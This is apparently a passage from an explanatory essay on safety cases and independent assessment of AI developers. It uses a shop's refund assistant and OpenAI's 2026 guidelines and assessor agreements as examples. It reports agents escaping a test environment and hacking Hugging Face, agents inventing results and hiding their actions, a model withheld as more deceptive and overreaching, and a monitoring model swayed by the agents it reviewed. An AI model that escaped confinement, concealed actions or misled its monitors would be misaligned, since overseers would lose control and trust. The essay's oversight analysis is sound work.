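The report shows which guarantees hold, but a manager also needs a reason to think they make the product fit for release. Engineers in safety-critical industries write this reasoning down as an assurance case, which they call a safety case when the subject is safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

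An assurance case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. The shop might claim that the assistant never refuses a customer who is owed a refund. The argument would be that the 30 days start at delivery, that the program applies this rule correctly to any date, and that the delivery dates it receives are right. The policy owner's decision supports the starting date, and the tests support the program, but nothing in the contract shows that the delivery dates are right. Writing out the argument exposes this gap before the assistant wrongly refuses the customer whose parcel was at the depot.

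*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to companies that develop the most capable models, and says they should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It does not cover businesses that build products on those models, but a shop can use the same structure on a smaller scale.

#### When AI writes the case

A language model can draft an assurance case in minutes, but the draft may contain circular reasoning that is hard to see. For example, it might cite the refund assistant's passing tests, clean review and high grades as three separate supports. If all three depend on the same reading of "receipt", the case relies on that reading being correct to show that the assistant is right.

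Some arithmetic shows how little the extra supports add. Suppose each item of evidence has a 10% chance of looking favourable when the claim is false. Two independent items would both mislead the manager 1% of the time. If half of each item's 10% comes from a misreading that affects them all at once, the chance for two items is

5% + 95% × (5 ÷ 95)²,

or about 5.3%. A third item of the same kind lowers it only to 5.0%.

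The argument can be circular even when the evidence is sound. A case usually includes a step such as "we have considered every way a refund could go wrong". If a model listed those ways, that step depends on the model having left nothing out.

To look for this problem, an engineer at the shop can cross out all the evidence that the builder's model family produced or interpreted, then see which claims still have support. The head of customer service can list ways the assistant might wrong a customer before she reads the case, then compare her list with the model's. The shop can also test whoever reviews the case, person or model, by planting errors in it, such as a result about amounts cited as support for a claim about dates. If a reviewer finds only 8 of 20 planted errors, another reviewer should read the case afterward.

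### OpenAI's safety cases for training

A frontier developer may need to make such an argument before a model is finished, because it can do damage during training. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers prepare structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

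The guidelines cover how developers train the model to behave, how they confine it and how they monitor it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese business news report by 卜, describes how OpenAI would review a case. Another employee looks for weaknesses in the argument, writes a dissent report and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

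The dissent report is the most useful part for detecting a circular case, because its author's job is to find what the case left out. It would lose much of its value if its author had a related model write it. AI already supplies some of the underlying evidence. Under the guidelines, agents find and repair faulty training environments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) adds that teams of the company's strongest models try to break out of the systems that confine them.

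A successful breakout is good evidence of a flaw in the defences, whoever achieves it, but a failed attempt by AI models is weaker evidence that the defences are safe. The models may miss the same route as the agents that helped to build the defences, or they may not attack as well as they can. A safety case that relies on failed attacks therefore also needs attacks by people or unrelated tools.

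By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before public release. Its internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The company also held back a model, GPT‑6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model had become more deceptive and more inclined to exceed its authority. This shows that OpenAI's internal checks can stop a release. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also thought users wouldn't have liked the model, so this was a fairly easy test, and a model that customers want but the safety case doesn't support would be a harder one.

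### Who checks the developers from outside

People who work for the developer write, criticise and approve these cases. Several kinds of organisation now examine AI companies from outside, and they differ in who pays them, what they can see and whether anyone has to act on their findings.

OpenAI has voluntary agreements with two publicly funded government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and found two new security flaws. The CAISI team first thought that nobody could exploit the flaws, but then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI patched the flaws within one business day, according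 to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

The UK institute received versions of the models with some safeguards removed, internal policies, and models that could monitor the product's reasoning. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. The work led to repairs, but each agreement depends on the company's consent.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some in which they invented results or tried to hide what they had done. METR wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of serious incidents,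 with the right to run the models involved and study their training data.

#### Six days at OpenAI

METR had a chance to do part of this after the Hugging Face attack. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and described the results in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they took no payment.

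They still depended on OpenAI in other ways. The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the company set the terms, let them read the agents' logs only in its offices and limited them to one week of a two-month incident. Cotra said they learned only on the last day how the agents had organised themselves. Even assessors who take no fee may need a company's goodwill to be invited back. The investigators acknowledged in a footnote that their work relies on good relationships with companies.

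The terms on redaction were better. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

#### The evaluators of November 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describe many of the terms.

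| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether the safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses the staff they can talk to and may withhold material |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a narrower study than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
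| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Some of the terms protect the assessors. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unwelcome. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm.

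This is less access than an employee has. An employee can read internal messages and choose whom to ask, and METR had proposed access to code and infrastructure close to that of an employee doing similar research. thezvi also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Still, Transluce's project examines whether the company's own tests are any good, which outsiders have rarely been able to study.

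The agreements followed a dispute over sharing information with outsiders. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it hadn't punished them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Even if that account is accurate, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor in interviews, which are among the few sources of evidence that no model has processed.

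### An independent assessor with the same model

An assessor can be organisationally independent of the developer and still use the developer's model to do the work, as Ghanem warned. This happened in the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI gave the investigators more than 1,000 very long transcripts. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators relied heavily on GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the models whose agents had taken part in the attack, because reading everything themselves was "completely infeasible" in the time available. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research later wrote that the AI's analyses often left out important details, were wrong or overconfident, or were very hard to understand. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told reporters that the AI was mostly "very credulous" and was often swayed by the reasoning of the agents it was examining.

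That is what shared failure would look like, but the investigation can't establish the cause. Another vendor's model might have accepted the agents' claims just as readily after thousands of pages of confident argument. The agents also used code words such as "ResetNexus", which confused the analysis and would probably have confused any outsider. To tell these causes apart, people would have to judge what the agents were doing in perhaps 100 passages, then compare how often GPT‑5.6 Sol and an unrelated model accepted the agents' false explanations.

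The investigators didn't notice the model lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have detected it. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but thought this would probably change with later models. Credulity is the more immediate problem, since it can occur without bad intent and the investigators observed it.

Earlier in the year, METR had advised Anthropic to use several different language models for important reviews. That can be hard for an assessor whose access terms allow it to read confidential logs only on the developer's premises, because using a competitor's model would mean sending the logs outside. A developer could solve this by letting assessors run an unrelated open model on a computer in its offices.

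Readers know about GPT‑5.6 Sol because the investigators described their method. Apollo has promised to publish its methods and limitations, which ought to include its AI tools, but a general promise lets the assessor decide how much detail to give. A useful disclosure would name each model and version, list the tasks it did, and give both the share of its findings that a person checked against the original records and its error rate on seeded faults. This could fit on half a page. Without it, someone comparing two assessments of the same product can't tell whether they are independent.

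### When findings bind

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the November agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary. The assessors write reports, while OpenAI's own executives hold the vetoes in its September guidelines. A bad report could embarrass the company or persuade an executive to use a veto, but it wouldn't by itself stop a training run.

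The EU's AI Act gives a regulator stronger powers. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate large-scale risks, or to check compliance when the developer's documents don't settle the question. It can appoint independent experts, so the developer doesn't choose its examiners, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 doesn't mention the experts' own AI tools, though the Commission could cover them in the detailed rules it must adopt under the article.

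Two California bills from 2025 took other approaches. SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that certification give developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. This protection would give developers a reason to seek certification, but those free to choose their certifier may look for a lenient one. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency. A public register of auditors would be a good place to record which models each one uses.

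Courts can also bind a company, though usually after the harm has happened. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

Developers may object that outsiders with real access would expose trade secrets and create new security risks. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, answers that assessors already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. Her comparison shows that inspection and confidentiality can coexist, but it leaves open who should pay, who should choose the inspectors and what they may publish. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. It could settle some of these questions for the industry,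 but the companies under assessment would then be writing the rules.

### Three functions that stay with people

Somebody has to decide what to do with an outside assessment, however good it is. Ghanem accepts that unrelated models, fixed-rule tools and proofs can supply much of the independence a check needs, but he argues that people should keep three functions, none of which involves approving each action.

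When the specification is wrong, only the people the system is meant to serve are entitled to correct it. A head of customer service, for example, may be worse at judging dates than the coding agent, but she decides whether a present opened on Christmas Day should count as late, because the policy is hers.

The second argument is about accountability. Current rules on AI make a named person or organisation answer for a system's risks. Ghanem thinks this matters even before anything goes wrong, because a manager who expects to justify a release will read the report more carefully. He accepts that this argument depends on current law, and that a country could assign responsibility differently.

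The last is the power to halt the system from outside. Somebody needs this power because an attacker who has corrupted a model may also have corrupted every check that runs on it. A simple program can trigger the stop, but a person still has to choose its thresholds and answer for relying on it.

A halt also has to be fast enough to limit losses. If a drill shows that the shop takes 40 minutes to switch off payments, and the assistant can pay 200 refunds of up to €500 in that time, a fault could cost up to €100,000 before anybody stops it. The shop can lower that figure by setting a daily cap on payments in a program that the assistant can't change.

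#### Can people use an authority they can't inform?

A manager can be formally responsible for approving a release, answering for it and stopping the system, yet control very little. If AI writes the safety case, the monitoring report and the summary of the specification, she knows only what AI has told her and may have no independent reason to decide differently. OpenAI's agents hacked through several systems for two months before anyone realised what they were doing, although the company could have stopped them at any time.

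This objection is better than the familiar one that people make mistakes, because it applies even to an excellent manager. Ghanem partly answers it by setting conditions for oversight. The person must be able to do the task unaided and have enough time and access to the evidence, and the organisation should measure all of these with seeded faults and halt drills. He wouldn't count an operator who can't meet these conditions as oversight, and a reviewer who never overrules a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing its work.

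The conditions are realistic for a refund assistant. The manager can read 30 decisions, phone a few customers and compare the payment total with the bank statement, all without relying on a model. The conditions are much harder to meet for a thousand agents whose transcripts three specialists couldn't read in six days. In that case, Ghanem's framework implies that the organisation should give the agents less freedom until somebody can follow what they do, which would put a company competing on speed at a disadvantage.

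A default can help when people don't understand enough to decide. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a training run stops if nobody answers a serious alert, so an attack doesn't continue just because a supervisor is distracted or overwhelmed. This works only for problems that set off an alert. Somebody must still decide when the run can restart, and that person will need evidence not written by the model itself.
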